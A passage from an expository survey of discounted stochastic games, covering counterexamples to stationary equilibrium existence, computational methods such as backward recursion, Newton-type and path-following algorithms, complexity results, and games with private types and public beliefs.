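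Let (v, x) be any candidate pair. Let V(t) be the two values that v assigns to C and D in state t, and W(t) the integral of V from t to 1, which is their payoff over all the states to the right of t.

1. V(t) is never (0, 0) before state 1. In absolute value, the larger of the two numbers is at least 11/16 of 1−t, because one of the losses always has size close to 1 and the future is too unlikely to cancel it.
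2. W changes at the rate −V, which is never zero, so W itself is non-zero at almost every t.
3. The mechanism makes V point against W, meaning that the product W·V is negative. The squared length of W has the derivative −2W·V, which is positive, so W gets longer as t increases.
4. No states lie to the right of 1, so W(1) = (0, 0). A length that keeps increasing cannot end at zero, and no pair (v, x) solves the system.

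The argument could fail if W pointed in exactly the direction that makes E or F indifferent, because they could then mix, and A and B could choose other points on the path. Levy therefore tilts these directions by a function of t that is as erratic as the path of a Brownian motion. Because W has a derivative at almost every t, it can point in one of the tilted directions only on a set of states with probability zero.

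The argument works for every positive discount factor, with finitely many players and actions and rewards that vary continuously with the state. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) shows that there is still no stationary equilibrium when the starting state is drawn from λ, which here puts half its weight on state 1 and spreads the rest evenly, because a stationary equilibrium for this random start would yield one for every starting state.

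With a public signal, this game does have a stationary solution. If the signal directs E and F to make their four pairs of guesses equally often, C's and D's losses average to zero in every state. W is then zero, so E and F are indifferent and willing to follow the signal. But the game lacks the kind of noise He and Sun require. From state t, the density is zero to the left of t and positive to the right, so the densities from different states together identify every point of the interval.

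Both C and D are needed. If a single player's payoff could be pushed to 1 in one slightly altered game and to −1 in another, then a third altered game nearby would have an equilibrium in which that player's payoff was exactly 0, and the joint system could use that equilibrium.

The original second example had the same arrangement of states but used a two-player game by Kohlberg and Mertens, whose equilibria form a closed loop. Levy needed each slightly altered version of that game to have equilibria only in the intended part of the loop, but some versions had equilibria elsewhere. McLennan then proved that no finite game could meet all the requirements of the construction. The correction replaced the loop with a path and added the erratic function. It did not affect the example with the infinite sequences.

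### Sets of payoffs instead of one value function

In a 1990 paper on repeated games, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti instead solved for a set of payoff vectors. A stochastic game has one such set, W(s), for each state s, and the recursion is as follows.

1. Start with sets that contain every conceivable payoff vector, such as all those with entries between −M/(1−δ) and M/(1−δ).
2. For a state s, choose a promised continuation payoff from W(s') for every action profile a and every next state s'. The promise may depend on s and a as well as on s'.
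3. Find the Nash equilibria of the one-stage game with these promises. The payoffs from all possible promises form the new W(s).
4. Repeat. The sets can only shrink, and under suitable compactness conditions they converge to the sets of all equilibrium payoffs when strategies may use public history.

A set is *self-generating* if every payoff in it results from promised continuation payoffs that are also in the set. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. The stopping example shows why the set must be bounded.

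The prisoners' dilemma of the 1964 section illustrates the method. With δ = 1/2, its only stationary equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 0, yet the set {(0,0), (2,2)} is self-generating. To generate (2,2), the players cooperate and are promised (2,2) if both do so and (0,0) otherwise. This gives them the same incentives as the trigger strategy. To generate (0,0), they defect and are promised (0,0) whatever they do.

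This approach avoids the obstacle on an interval because no single function has to reappear as its own continuation value. A promise can depend on the state just left, so the players can divide the next states differently after each state, as in the results with memory. The recursion doesn't use Kakutani's theorem to find the largest solution, so the payoff sets need not be convex. They do have to stay nonempty, which the 1987 existence theorem guarantees. Both of Levy's games therefore have equilibria with memory.

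However, the method finds only the set of payoffs that players could earn in each state, not which of them they will earn. The folk theorem implies that these sets are large when players are patient. The strategies behind a payoff may depend on a long history, and a computer must store a whole set for every state. Levy noted in 2013 that it was still not known whether, under the density condition, an equilibrium always exists in strategies that depend only on the date and the state.

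### How far existence extends

Page's first 2016 paper defines a class of approximable games and conjectures that it is the largest class for which one can prove that stationary equilibria exist. A set-valued map is *approximable* if there are continuous functions whose graphs lie as close as desired to its graph. A game is approximable if its equilibrium payoffs, or its equilibria, give rise to such a map. Continuous functions from a compact convex set to itself have fixed points, so an approximable map from such a set to itself also has one if its graph is closed, even if its images are not convex. The class includes Duggan's games, those of He and Sun, and games in which the players affect one another only weakly.

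The main reason for the conjecture is that approximability follows if the relevant sets are *contractible*, meaning one can shrink them continuously to a point. A closed loop is not contractible, and Page attributes the counterexamples to loops of equilibria. That explanation fits the 2013 construction better than the corrected one, where the equilibria between A and B form a contractible path with two ends. The conjecture may still be true, but the correction weakens the case for it.

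In 2022, Fu and Page claimed that every game meeting the usual conditions has a stationary equilibrium, which contradicts the eight-player game. They withdrew the argument the next year. Fu and Page (2023), in *Corrigendum to “A Fixed Point Theorem for Measurable Selection Valued Correspondences”*, explain that the value they had found for each player was that player's payoff in *some* equilibrium, but not necessarily the same equilibrium for all players. In the market that can support only one firm, for example, each firm earns 9 in one of the solutions, but no solution gives 9 to both.

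In *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property, and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria”* (2023), Fu and Page replace the old theorem with a new one, asserting that stationary equilibria always exist if no single state has positive probability under λ. This too appears to conflict with the eight-player game. State 1 is the only state in that game with positive probability, and one could replace it with an interval of states that pay nothing and that play never leaves. The proof of non-existence would still hold unchanged.

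The weak step in Fu and Page's proof appears to be the claim that if the running averages of equilibrium payoff functions converge in almost every state, the limit must also consist of equilibrium payoffs. In the coordination game, when the players alternate between A and B on ever thinner slices, the running averages of their rewards converge to 1.5 in almost every state, but 1.5 is not an equilibrium payoff. Without a further assumption in the theorem, the counterexample stands and Page's boundary remains a conjecture.

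## 1969 to 2026: computing the joint solution when backward recursion does not settle

Fink's and Takahashi's proofs guarantee a joint solution in finite games but give no way to find one. Backward recursion finds one in zero-sum games. For the two advertising firms, it cycles forever when it starts from zero but converges from some other terminal payoffs. Near either of the solutions in which only one firm advertises, a small error in the values does not change what either firm wants to do, so recursion shrinks the error as if the strategies were fixed.

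In 2005 Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, described a game that has no solution of this kind.

### The keep/send game

The game has two players and two states. Only player 1 moves in state 1, and only player 2 moves in state 2. The mover can *keep*, which leaves the state unchanged, or *send*, which switches to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4.

| Move | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
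|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The game has no stationary equilibrium in pure strategies. If player 1 always sends, player 2 wants to send the game back to collect another 3. If player 2 always sends, player 1 earns nothing by sending and prefers to keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 has nothing to gain in state 1 and keeps too. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send because he would earn 3 per stage in state 2.

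In the stationary equilibrium both players must therefore randomise, so each must be indifferent between the two moves. For player 1, keeping for ever is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4, so v₁(1) = 4. Sending must be worth the same, so (3/4)v₁(2) = 4 and v₁(2) = 16/3. The same reasoning for player 2 gives v₂(2) = 4 and v₂(1) = 16/3.

Each player's probability of sending then follows from the other player's values. In state 2, player 1 gets 3 + (3/4)(16/3) = 7 if player 2 keeps and (3/4)(4) = 3 if player 2 sends. The average must be 16/3, so player 2 sends with probability 5/12. In state 1, player 2 gets (3/4)(16/3) = 4 if player 1 keeps and 3 + (3/4)(4) = 6 if player 1 sends. The average must again be 16/3, so player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

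Backward recursion from 0 gives the following moves and values, rounded to two decimals.

| Stages left | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | v₁(1), v₁(2) | v₂(1), v₂(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep | 1, 3 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | send | keep | 2.25, 5.25 | 3.75, 1.75 |
| 3 | send | send | 3.94, 1.69 | 4.31, 2.81 |
| 4 | keep | send | 3.95, 2.95 | 3.23, 3.23 |
| 5 | keep | keep | 3.96, 5.21 | 2.43, 3.43 |
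| 6 | keep | keep | 3.97, 6.91 | 1.82, 3.57 |

With seven stages left, the moves are send/keep again, and from there they repeat every five stages. A player's move depends only on the difference between that player's values in the two states. Player 1 sends if v₁(2) exceeds v₁(1) by more than 4/3, and player 2 sends if v₂(1) exceeds v₂(2) by more than 4/3. When player 1 keeps and player 2 sends, as with four stages left, both states lead to state 1. The two states then differ only in that stage's rewards, so v₁(1) is 1 above v₁(2) and player 2's two values are equal. These differences are the same whenever the moves are keep/send, so the same five pairs of moves must follow.

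Player 1's value in state 2 could not settle at 16/3 even if the moves were less regular. Suppose all the values were close to the stationary ones. At the next step, v₁(2) would be about 7 if player 2 kept and about 3 if player 2 sent. Only a mixture gives 16/3, and player 2 mixes only if v₂(1) − v₂(2) is exactly 4/3. Recursion from 0 produces only fractions whose denominators are powers of 4, so this difference never occurs. Each step therefore has only one equilibrium, and a different rule for choosing among equilibria doesn't help.

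Backward recursion can also leave the solution when it starts from the correct values. Zinkevich and colleagues study a rule in which a tied player makes the move that gives the two players the larger total, and they prove that recursion with this rule does not converge to the stationary values from any starting point. At the stationary values, the rule makes player 2 choose to keep, which raises v₁(2) from 16/3 to 7.

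The five-stage pattern is an equilibrium if both players know the date. Zinkevich and colleagues call it a *cyclic equilibrium*, in which the players go through a list of stationary strategies in a fixed order forever and no player can gain by deviating at any date. The players make the moves in the reverse of the order in which recursion finds them. In this cycle, player 1's value in state 1 varies with the date between about 5.19 and 6.82, and player 2's value in state 2 stays above 4.27. Both values are 4 in the stationary equilibrium.

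Zinkevich and colleagues also ran recursion on randomly generated games with a discount factor of 3/4. When the players took turns, recursion reached a cycle of at most 100 stages in 99.99% of games. Of the games where it found no stationary equilibrium, 48% had none without randomisation, and the rest had one that recursion missed. In 26% of the games where both players moved at once, with ten states and three actions each, none of the eight rules they tried for valuing the one-stage games led to a stationary equilibrium.

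### Why the action values are not enough

Many learning algorithms store a *state-action value*, or Q value, for each action in each state. It is the reward plus the discounted continuation value, which makes it an entry in the one-stage game's payoff table. A single decision-maker needs only these values, because choosing the action with the highest Q value is optimal.

At the equilibrium of the keep/send game, the Q values are:

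| Move | Player 1's Q value | Player 2's Q value |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

Each mover is indifferent, so the table is consistent with any probability of sending. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that Q values alone do not determine the equilibrium strategies in such games. For any game of this type, there is another with different rewards and the same equilibrium Q values, but different equilibrium strategies.

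We get such a partner here if player 2 earns 1/4 instead of 0 both when player 1 keeps and when player 2 sends. Player 1 then sends with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3, and v₂(1) is 5 instead of 16/3. The table does not change, because the extra 1/4 offsets the lower continuation value (1/4 + (3/4)(5) = 4). An algorithm that computes strategies from the table alone must give the same answer for both games, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

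In this example, the state values determine player 1's probabilities. Player 2's value in state 1 is an average of 4 and 6, weighted by those probabilities. If v₂(1) is 16/3, player 1 must send with probability 2/3, and if it is 5, with probability 1/2. Hansen and Nie extend this to all two-player games in which the players take turns. Given the state values of a stationary equilibrium and the rules of the game, they compute the Q values, allow only the moves that are best for the mover, and choose probabilities that give the other player the stated value. These conditions are linear, so linear programming solves them quickly.

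The two results are compatible because condition (A) needs only the Q values, while condition (B) also needs the state values, and (B) determines the probabilities in the keep/send game. Zinkevich and colleagues mentioned storing both kinds of value as a possible solution but did not pursue it. Storing both would not stop the cycling by itself, because Hansen and Nie's procedure starts from the correct values, and recursion never reaches them.

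### Playing today's solution for ever

Backward recursion solves the one-stage games and uses the resulting strategies for only one stage. In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed using them forever. Their algorithm for zero-sum games has three steps.

1. Solve the matrix game in each state, using the current continuation values.
2. Compute what the players would earn if both used these mixed actions for ever. This means solving the linear equations in (B).
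3. Take these payoffs as the new continuation values and return to step 1.

Wherever the Shapley operator is smooth, this is Newton's method, which replaces a curve with its tangent line, finds the line's solution and repeats. In the one-state example from Shapley's games, whose value is 2 − 2/√3 ≈ 0.845299, it starts from 0 and reaches 0.857 after one step and 0.845304 after two. The third step is correct to about twelve decimal places, whereas backward recursion is still off by 0.007 after three steps.

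The method can also cycle, as Johannes van der Wal showed in the late 1970s. Here is a small made-up example with one state and δ = 3/4. If player 1 chooses the top row, player 2 can either pay 1 and continue or pay 2 and end the game. If player 1 chooses the bottom row, player 2 pays nothing and the game continues. The one-stage matrix is

[[1 + 3v/4, 2], [3v/4, 3v/4]].

At v = 0, player 1 chooses the top row and player 2 pays 1 and continues. Repeating these choices for ever is worth 4. At v = 4, the matrix is [[4, 2], [3, 3]], and player 1 prefers the bottom row, which guarantees 3. Repeating that choice for ever is worth 0, so the algorithm returns to v = 0. Backward recursion would find the true value, which is 2, with player 1 choosing the top row and player 2 ending the game at once.

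In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski proposed a repair that measures the error by the squared difference between the two sides of Shapley's equation and shortens the step if a full one does not reduce the error enough. In the example, a half step from 0 lands on 2, the correct value. Filar and Tolwinski gave a proof that their version always converges, but Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) found small games in which it loops forever. The modified algorithm they propose is guaranteed to converge, and in their tests it was several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent algorithms.

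In games that are not zero-sum, one can replace the matrix game's solution with a Nash equilibrium of the one-stage game, but this also fails on the keep/send game. Starting from values of 0, both players keep. Given the values of both keeping forever, player 1 switches to sending. Given the values of that new pair of strategies, player 2 switches to sending as well. Player 1 then returns to keeping, followed by player 2, and the cycle of four strategy pairs repeats. The same sequence of deviations ruled out a stationary equilibrium without randomisation.

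### One minimisation problem

Filar, Schultz, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1991) turned the joint system into a nonlinear program, which asks a computer to minimise a quantity subject to constraints. The unknowns are all the values v and all the probabilities x. The constraints require that, in the one-stage game at each state, no action of player i earn more than v_i(s) against the other players' mixed actions. The quantity to minimise is the sum, over players and states, of

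v_i(s) − the payoff that x gives player i in the one-stage game at s.

No term in this sum can be negative, because a player's payoff from x is an average of the payoffs from single actions, and none of those exceeds v_i(s). If the sum is 0, every term is 0, so the values equal the payoffs from x, which is (B), and no action does better, which is (A). Conversely, every stationary equilibrium gives a sum of 0, so the minimum is 0 and the program attains it exactly at the stationary equilibria.

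In the keep/send game, suppose both players always keep. The constraints require v₁(2) to be at least 12, because player 1 earns 3 per stage in state 2, and v₁(1) to be at least 9, because player 1 could send. If player 1 keeps in state 1, the one-stage payoff is 1 + (3/4)(9) = 7.75, which leaves a term of 9 − 7.75 = 1.25. The other terms are 0, so the sum is 1.25. The sum is 0 at the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 with the correct values.

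If the sum equals η for a candidate, no player can gain more than η/(1−δ) by deviating from it. When both players keep, this bound is 1.25/0.25 = 5. Player 1 would gain exactly that much by sending, which would raise their payoff from 4 to 9.

The sum contains products of unknown probabilities with each other and with unknown values, so the problem is not convex. Standard software improves a candidate in small steps and may stop where no small change helps, even though the sum is still positive. The user can tell that such a point is not an equilibrium because the minimum is known to be 0, and can try again from another starting point.

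### Updating one firm at a time

Pakes and McGuire (1994) designed an algorithm to compute equilibria in models of an industry where firms invest to improve their products and may enter or leave. The state consists of the quality of every firm's product. The algorithm avoids solving a one-stage game for all firms in every state because that takes a lot of computation.

1. Store a guess of each firm's value and strategy in every state.
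2. In each state, compute each firm's best decision, taking the stored strategies of its rivals and the stored continuation values as given.
3. Replace the stored strategies and values by the new ones, and repeat until they barely change.

This amounts to applying Takahashi's map repeatedly, choosing one best reply each time, so it can cycle as that map did in the coordination game. If the process settles, the result satisfies both conditions up to a small tolerance. It cannot settle in the keep/send game, which has no stationary equilibrium without randomisation. If the moves stopped changing, the values would converge to the payoffs from those moves, and the moves would form such an equilibrium.

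Applied models often avoid that problem. Investment can vary continuously, and the modeller can add private random payoffs, as Blevins and Jeong do, so a firm's behaviour responds smoothly to its prospects. Averaging the old and new strategies also helps in some models, but the algorithm still cannot find some equilibria. Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite showed this in 2010 for a model in which firms' costs fall as they gain experience and rise as they forget. Between two equilibria that the algorithm could find, there was often one that it could not, because small errors near it grow with each update.

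The number of states is another obstacle. Five firms with 20 quality levels each give 3.2 million states. If the firms are interchangeable, only the number of firms at each level matters, which reduces the total to 42,504. Even this smaller total rises quickly with each additional firm.

### Following a path from an easy game

In a 2004 paper, Herings and Peeters proved that the number of stationary equilibria is odd for almost all rewards and gave a method for computing one. They start from a game that is easy to solve and gradually change it into the real one, tracking the solution along the way. Their method extends one that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised for ordinary games.

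Each player begins with a fixed guess about how the others will behave. The players put weight t, between 0 and 1, on the others' actual strategies and weight 1 − t on the guess. At t = 0 each player responds only to the guess and so solves a one-person problem. At t = 1 the guess plays no role and the solution is a stationary equilibrium of the original game.

The keep/send game is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose each player guesses that the other sends with probability 1/2. Player 1 prefers to send if it believes player 2 sends with probability below 5/12, and player 2 prefers to send if it believes player 1 sends with probability above 2/3.

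| Weight t on actual strategies | Player 1's probability of sending | Player 2's probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| at 1/6 | rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| from 1/6 to 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| at 1/3 | 1 | rises from 0 to 1/4 |
| from 1/3 to 1 | 1/2 + 1/(6t), falling to 2/3 | 1/2 − 1/(12t), rising to 5/12 |

At first both players keep, because keeping is the better reply to a rival who tosses a coin. As t grows, player 1 gives more weight to player 2's keeping, and at t = 1/6 starts to send. Player 2 responds, and from t = 1/3 onwards both randomise. The path ends at the only stationary equilibrium.

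The path has to include the parts where t stays the same while a probability changes. In other games, t may have to decrease before it can increase again. A method that only raised t step by step and looked for a nearby solution would lose the path at such points.

For almost all games, a single path starts at t = 0 and ends at one equilibrium at t = 1. Other paths join any remaining equilibria in pairs, so the total is odd. Since one starting guess leads to one equilibrium, the user may never learn about the others. In games with exact ties or symmetries, the path may branch.

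Software has trouble following a path with corners like those in the table. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann, Poensgen and von Schenk, who wrote the free Python package sgamesolver, add a small bonus that depends on the logarithm of each probability. The bonus smooths the path by keeping every probability above zero, and it shrinks to zero as t reaches 1. Path-following is the most dependable of the methods here for general games of moderate size, but no one has a useful bound on the path's length.

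### How hard the problem is

PPAD is a class of problems in which the task is to find another end of a path in a network, given one end. The network is too large to write out, but a quick calculation finds the neighbours of any point. Another end always exists, but no one knows an algorithm that finds it in *polynomial time* (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input). A problem in PPAD is *PPAD-complete* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class.

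Finding an approximate stationary equilibrium, from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, is PPAD-complete. Hansen and Nie report that two groups separately proved that the problem belongs to PPAD: Deng and colleagues, in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, and Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford. The problem was already known to be at least as hard as any other in PPAD, even for games with a single state, because these include ordinary two-player games repeated forever.

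More surprisingly, the problem is still PPAD-hard when the players take turns. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved this for games with many players, even with δ = 1/2, and Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved the same for two players. Both proofs work for some small, unspecified ε. When players take turns, every one-stage game is a choice by one person, which is trivial to solve, so the difficulty must come from the way values and strategies depend on each other.

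In a paper of October 2025, Hansen and Nie prove that the problem is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and payoffs are multiplied by 1−δ. Their proof builds a game that imitates a logic circuit. Each wire is a state in which one player chooses between actions 0 and 1. The wire is "false" if the player chooses 1 with probability below about 0.05, and "true" if that probability is above about 0.93.

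In a NOT gate, player 1 chooses between two actions in state v. Action 1 leads to a fixed reward. Action 0 leads to state u, where player 1 earns a reward of 1 if player 2 chooses action 1. If u is "true", meaning player 2 chooses action 1 there, player 1 expects a high reward and chooses action 0, so v is "false". If u is "false", player 1 chooses action 1 for the fixed reward, so v is "true". Similar constructions give the other gates. The circuit may contain loops. Any approximate stationary equilibrium gives a consistent set of signals for the circuit, and finding such a set is PPAD-hard.

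Hansen and Nie prove that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player, turn-taking game also belongs to PPAD, so this problem is PPAD-complete too. The proof uses a map on values alone. The mover's new value is the value of the mover's best action. The other player's new value can be any number from the lowest to the highest value that the mover's best actions give that player. In the keep/send game, player 2's new value in state 1 can be anything from 4 to 6, which includes the correct value, 16/3. Given a fixed point of the map, the linear program described earlier finds the strategies.

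Because the map never multiplies one unknown by another, a game with rational data has at least one rational equilibrium. In Shapley's games, where players move at the same time, equilibrium may require irrational probabilities. The approach does not extend to three players because, when one player moves, the same probabilities must produce the values of both other players, and keeping each value within its own interval does not ensure this.

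Some three-player games have only irrational equilibria. In Hansen and Nie's example, the players take turns in a circle, and the mover can pass or stop the game. With one choice of parameters and δ = 1/2, a player who stops earns 1, the player who moved just before earns about 66.6, and the third player loses about 97.1. Each player wants the next one to stop but fears that the next one will pass and the one after that will stop. In the only stationary equilibrium, every player passes with probability (1612 − 252√2)/1367, or about 0.919.

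Hansen and Nie use such games to show that finding an exact equilibrium with four players is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. The sum can be so close to the whole number that no one knows how many digits are needed to tell them apart. It remains open whether three-player games are equally hard, and whether finding exact equilibria of turn-taking games with three or more players is as hard as finding them in ordinary games with that many players.

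### Zero-sum games in late 2026

Hansen and Nie also listed two open questions about zero-sum games. The first was whether *simple stochastic games* can be solved in polynomial time. In these games, two players and chance take turns moving a token, and one player tries to bring it to a target. Solving them is equivalent to solving all turn-taking discounted zero-sum games. The second question was how hard it is to find optimal strategies when both players move at once.

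Backward recursion converges in all the discounted versions, but if δ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰, it may need some 2.5 billion steps to cut the error by a factor of ten. Writing down this δ takes only about 30 binary digits, and the running time of a polynomial-time algorithm would have to grow at most polynomially with the number of digits.

Two works from October 2026 gave algorithms that run in *quasipolynomial* time, which is slightly slower than polynomial. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, includes such algorithms for turn-taking stochastic games. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reaches a similar bound with a more general method. Its algorithm finds the fixed point of any map that, like Shapley's, is a contraction when distance is measured by the largest difference in any coordinate.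 The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and repeatedly moves one of each pair of opposite faces inwards. To decide which face is safe to move, it splits the coordinates into two halves and solves a smaller problem for each. It solves simple stochastic games exactly and approximates the values of Shapley's games when the players move simultaneously. Soleymani and Farina call finding a polynomial-time version the central open problem.

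A paper from the following month, Lu, Xiao and Fang's *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026), appears to contain one, although its subject is turn-taking games in which chance moves in only a few states. The method treats a chance state as if it ended the game with an unknown payoff x, and the rest of the game then determines the state's actual value. That value minus x always falls as x rises, so exactly one x equals the value. Repeating this for every chance state gives a polynomial algorithm for any fixed number of chance states, but the exponent doubles with each additional one.

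But one lemma in their proof applies to every map that never increases the largest coordinate difference between two points. It gives an algorithm that finds an approximate fixed point in time polynomial in the number of coordinates and digits of accuracy, and its proof covers contractions with a factor very close to 1. At the coordinate where a guess is furthest from the fixed point, the map moves the guess in the right direction. This coordinate is unknown, so the algorithm assigns weights to a huge number of hypotheses and raises the weights of those that fit the observed directions. The construction comes from an OpenAI preprint on linear programming.

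By the reductions that Soleymani and Farina describe, this would solve simple stochastic games and approximate the values of Shapley's games in polynomial time. Near-optimal strategies would follow, since a player who uses the matrices built from almost correct values loses very little. This appears to settle whether simple stochastic games have a polynomial-time algorithm, but neither Lu and colleagues nor anyone else has yet said so in print. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, published in the same month, still call the existence of such an algorithm a major open problem.

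The lemma doesn't help with exact solutions when both players move at once, since the values may be irrational. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that computing them exactly is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. The lemma also doesn't settle games in which players care about their long-run average reward. A discounted game can approximate such a game, but its discount factor may have to be so close to 1 that writing it down takes exponentially many digits. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that a proposed approximation of these long-run average values can be checked in polynomial time, given a suitable certificate. It is still open whether such an approximation can be computed in polynomial time.

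## 2013 to 2019: private information, with a public belief as the state

In all the games so far, every player observes the state, which is often unrealistic. A company that bids to supply electricity knows its own costs but can only guess its rivals', and its bids give them clues about its costs. Vasal and colleagues mention power markets and repeated auctions of advertising space as games of this kind.

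In their model, each player i has a *type* τ_i, one of finitely many, which only that player observes. Actions are public. Player i's next type is τ_i' with probability Q_i(τ_i'|τ_i,a), where a is the list of everyone's actions. Given the actions, the players' types change independently. Player i's reward r_i(τ,a) may depend on all the players' types τ. If it does, the players must not see their rewards during play, since a reward could reveal a rival's type.

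The main example is a public goods game. In each round, two players decide at the same time whether to contribute. Both receive 1 if at least one of them contributes and 0 if neither does. Contributing costs 0.2 to a low-cost player and 1.2 to a high-cost player, and these types never change. A high-cost player loses 0.2 by contributing even if the rival does not. A low-cost player would rather contribute and earn 0.8 than have no one contribute, but does best when only the rival contributes.

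A low-cost player therefore has a reason to look like a high-cost one. In economics, *signalling* means taking an action that reveals something about a player's type and so changes how others behave later. Michael Spence's classic example is a worker who uses education to show ability to an employer.

### Turning the history into a belief

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of strategies and beliefs. After every history, each player's strategy must be optimal given that player's beliefs about the others' types, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Strategies and beliefs therefore depend on each other. For example, a player's decision to contribute depends on what contributing would reveal, which in turn depends on which types contribute. In general, one has to solve for strategies and beliefs at all dates at once, and the number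 of histories grows quickly. Two players with two actions each can produce over a million public histories in ten rounds.

In 2013 Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published a way to shorten the history for teams, whose members share one objective but observe different things. They imagine a coordinator that sees only what every member sees. Because the coordinator doesn't know the members' types, it gives each member a *prescription*, which lists an action or mixed action for each type the member might have. Anyone who knows the prescriptions and sees the actions can work out the probability of each type. This distribution is the *public belief*, π.

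In the model of Vasal and colleagues, π consists of a separate distribution π_i for each player, because the types are independent given the public actions. γ_i(a_i|τ_i) is the probability that player i's prescription gives to action a_i for type τ_i. After the players choose a, Bayes' rule gives

π_i'(τ_i') = Σ π_i(τ_i) γ_i(a_i|τ_i) Q_i(τ_i'|τ_i,a) / Σ π_i(τ_i) γ_i(a_i|τ_i),

where both sums run over τ_i. F(π,γ,a) denotes the new belief about all the players. If no type was supposed to choose a_i, the denominator is 0. In that case Vasal and colleagues ignore the surprise and update the belief only for the usual changes of type.

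A *structured* strategy uses only the public belief and the player's current type. Vasal and colleagues prove that players can obtain with structured strategies any expected rewards they can obtain with general ones. But not every equilibrium has a structured counterpart. Translating one player's strategy into structured form requires the other players' strategies too, so a deviation by one player may change the structured strategies of several. If each player has only one type, for example, the belief never changes, and a structured equilibrium of a repeated game is a stationary one. The trigger strategy in the prisoners' dilemma is then a perfect Bayesian equilibrium but not a structured one. Vasal and colleagues do not claim that structured equilibria are better or worse for the players than other equilibria.

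Nayyar and other co-authors had applied the coordinator idea to games in 2014, but they assumed that beliefs do not depend on the players' strategies. This assumption removes the circular dependence between beliefs and strategies, but it also rules out signalling. Vasal and colleagues drop it.

### The recursion and the joint system

With a last stage, the calculation has a backward pass and a forward pass. The backward pass is the usual backward recursion, with beliefs in place of observed states. At each stage, and for every possible belief π, it finds prescriptions γ such that, for each player i and each type τ_i,

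γ_i(·|τ_i) maximises the expected value of r_i(τ,a) + δ V_i(F(π,γ,a), τ_i'),

where V_i is the value function already computed for the next stage. The expectation draws the other players' types from π and their actions from γ. This pass has to cover every belief because it does not yet show which ones will occur. The forward pass starts from the initial belief, looks up the prescriptions for it, and uses F to find the next belief after each possible combination of actions.

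Without a last stage, the counterparts of conditions (A) and (B), for every belief π, player i and type τ_i, are:

(A′) γ_i(·|τ_i) maximises the expected value of r_i(τ,a) + δ V_i(F(π,γ,a), τ_i'), given that the other players use γ.

(B′) V_i(π,τ_i) = the expected value of r_i(τ,a) + δ V_i(F(π,γ,a), τ_i') when all players use γ.

Vasal and colleagues call this a "joint fixed-point equation" in V and γ. The rule that turns a belief into prescriptions is the same at every date, so it is stationary in the sense used for observed states. The players' behaviour still changes over time because the belief changes.

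The system is large even in small games. In the public-goods game, a belief is a point in a square whose coordinates are the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 have high costs. A 101 by 101 grid contains 10,201 beliefs, each with four probabilities of contributing and four values, for over 80,000 unknowns. These must be solved for together, because an action usually moves the belief to another part of the square.

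### Why a deviation leaves the belief update unchanged

In (A′), player i chooses the prescription γ_i, which also enters the update F and determines what the others infer from player i's action. When player i considers a different mixed action, the γ_i inside F stays fixed, because the others cannot see the new plan and still interpret the action by the equilibrium prescription. So the solution γ_i must be a best choice when F already uses γ_i. This is a fixed-point condition even for one player, whereas an ordinary maximisation would vary γ_i in both places.

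A version of the public-goods game with two rounds and no discounting shows the difference. Suppose each player has high costs with probability 0.1. In the second round high-cost players never contribute, and a low-cost player contributes if the rival's probability of contributing is below 0.8. Several equilibria are possible for some beliefs, and Vasal and colleagues use the following:

- If each player has high costs with probability below 0.2, low-cost players randomise so that each player contributes with overall probability 0.8.
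- If this is true of only one player, that player contributes when low-cost and the other never does.
- If it is true of neither, both contribute when low-cost.

It can therefore be useful to seem high-cost, because the rival may then have to pay. In the symmetric equilibrium, a low-cost player contributes in the first round with probability 20/27, or about 0.74, and a high-cost player never does. The overall probability of a contribution is 2/3. By Bayes' rule, a player who does not contribute has high costs with probability 0.1/(1/3) = 0.3. (The formula that Vasal and colleagues print for this probability gives 0.13, but the equilibrium works only with 0.3.)

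A low-cost player who contributes in the first round earns 0.8 in each round, 1.6 in total. One who does not contribute earns 1 in both rounds if the rival contributes in the first, because the rival has then revealed low costs and will contribute again. If the rival does not contribute either, the player earns 0 and then 0.8. The expected total is (2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 0.8 = 1.6, so the player is willing to randomise.

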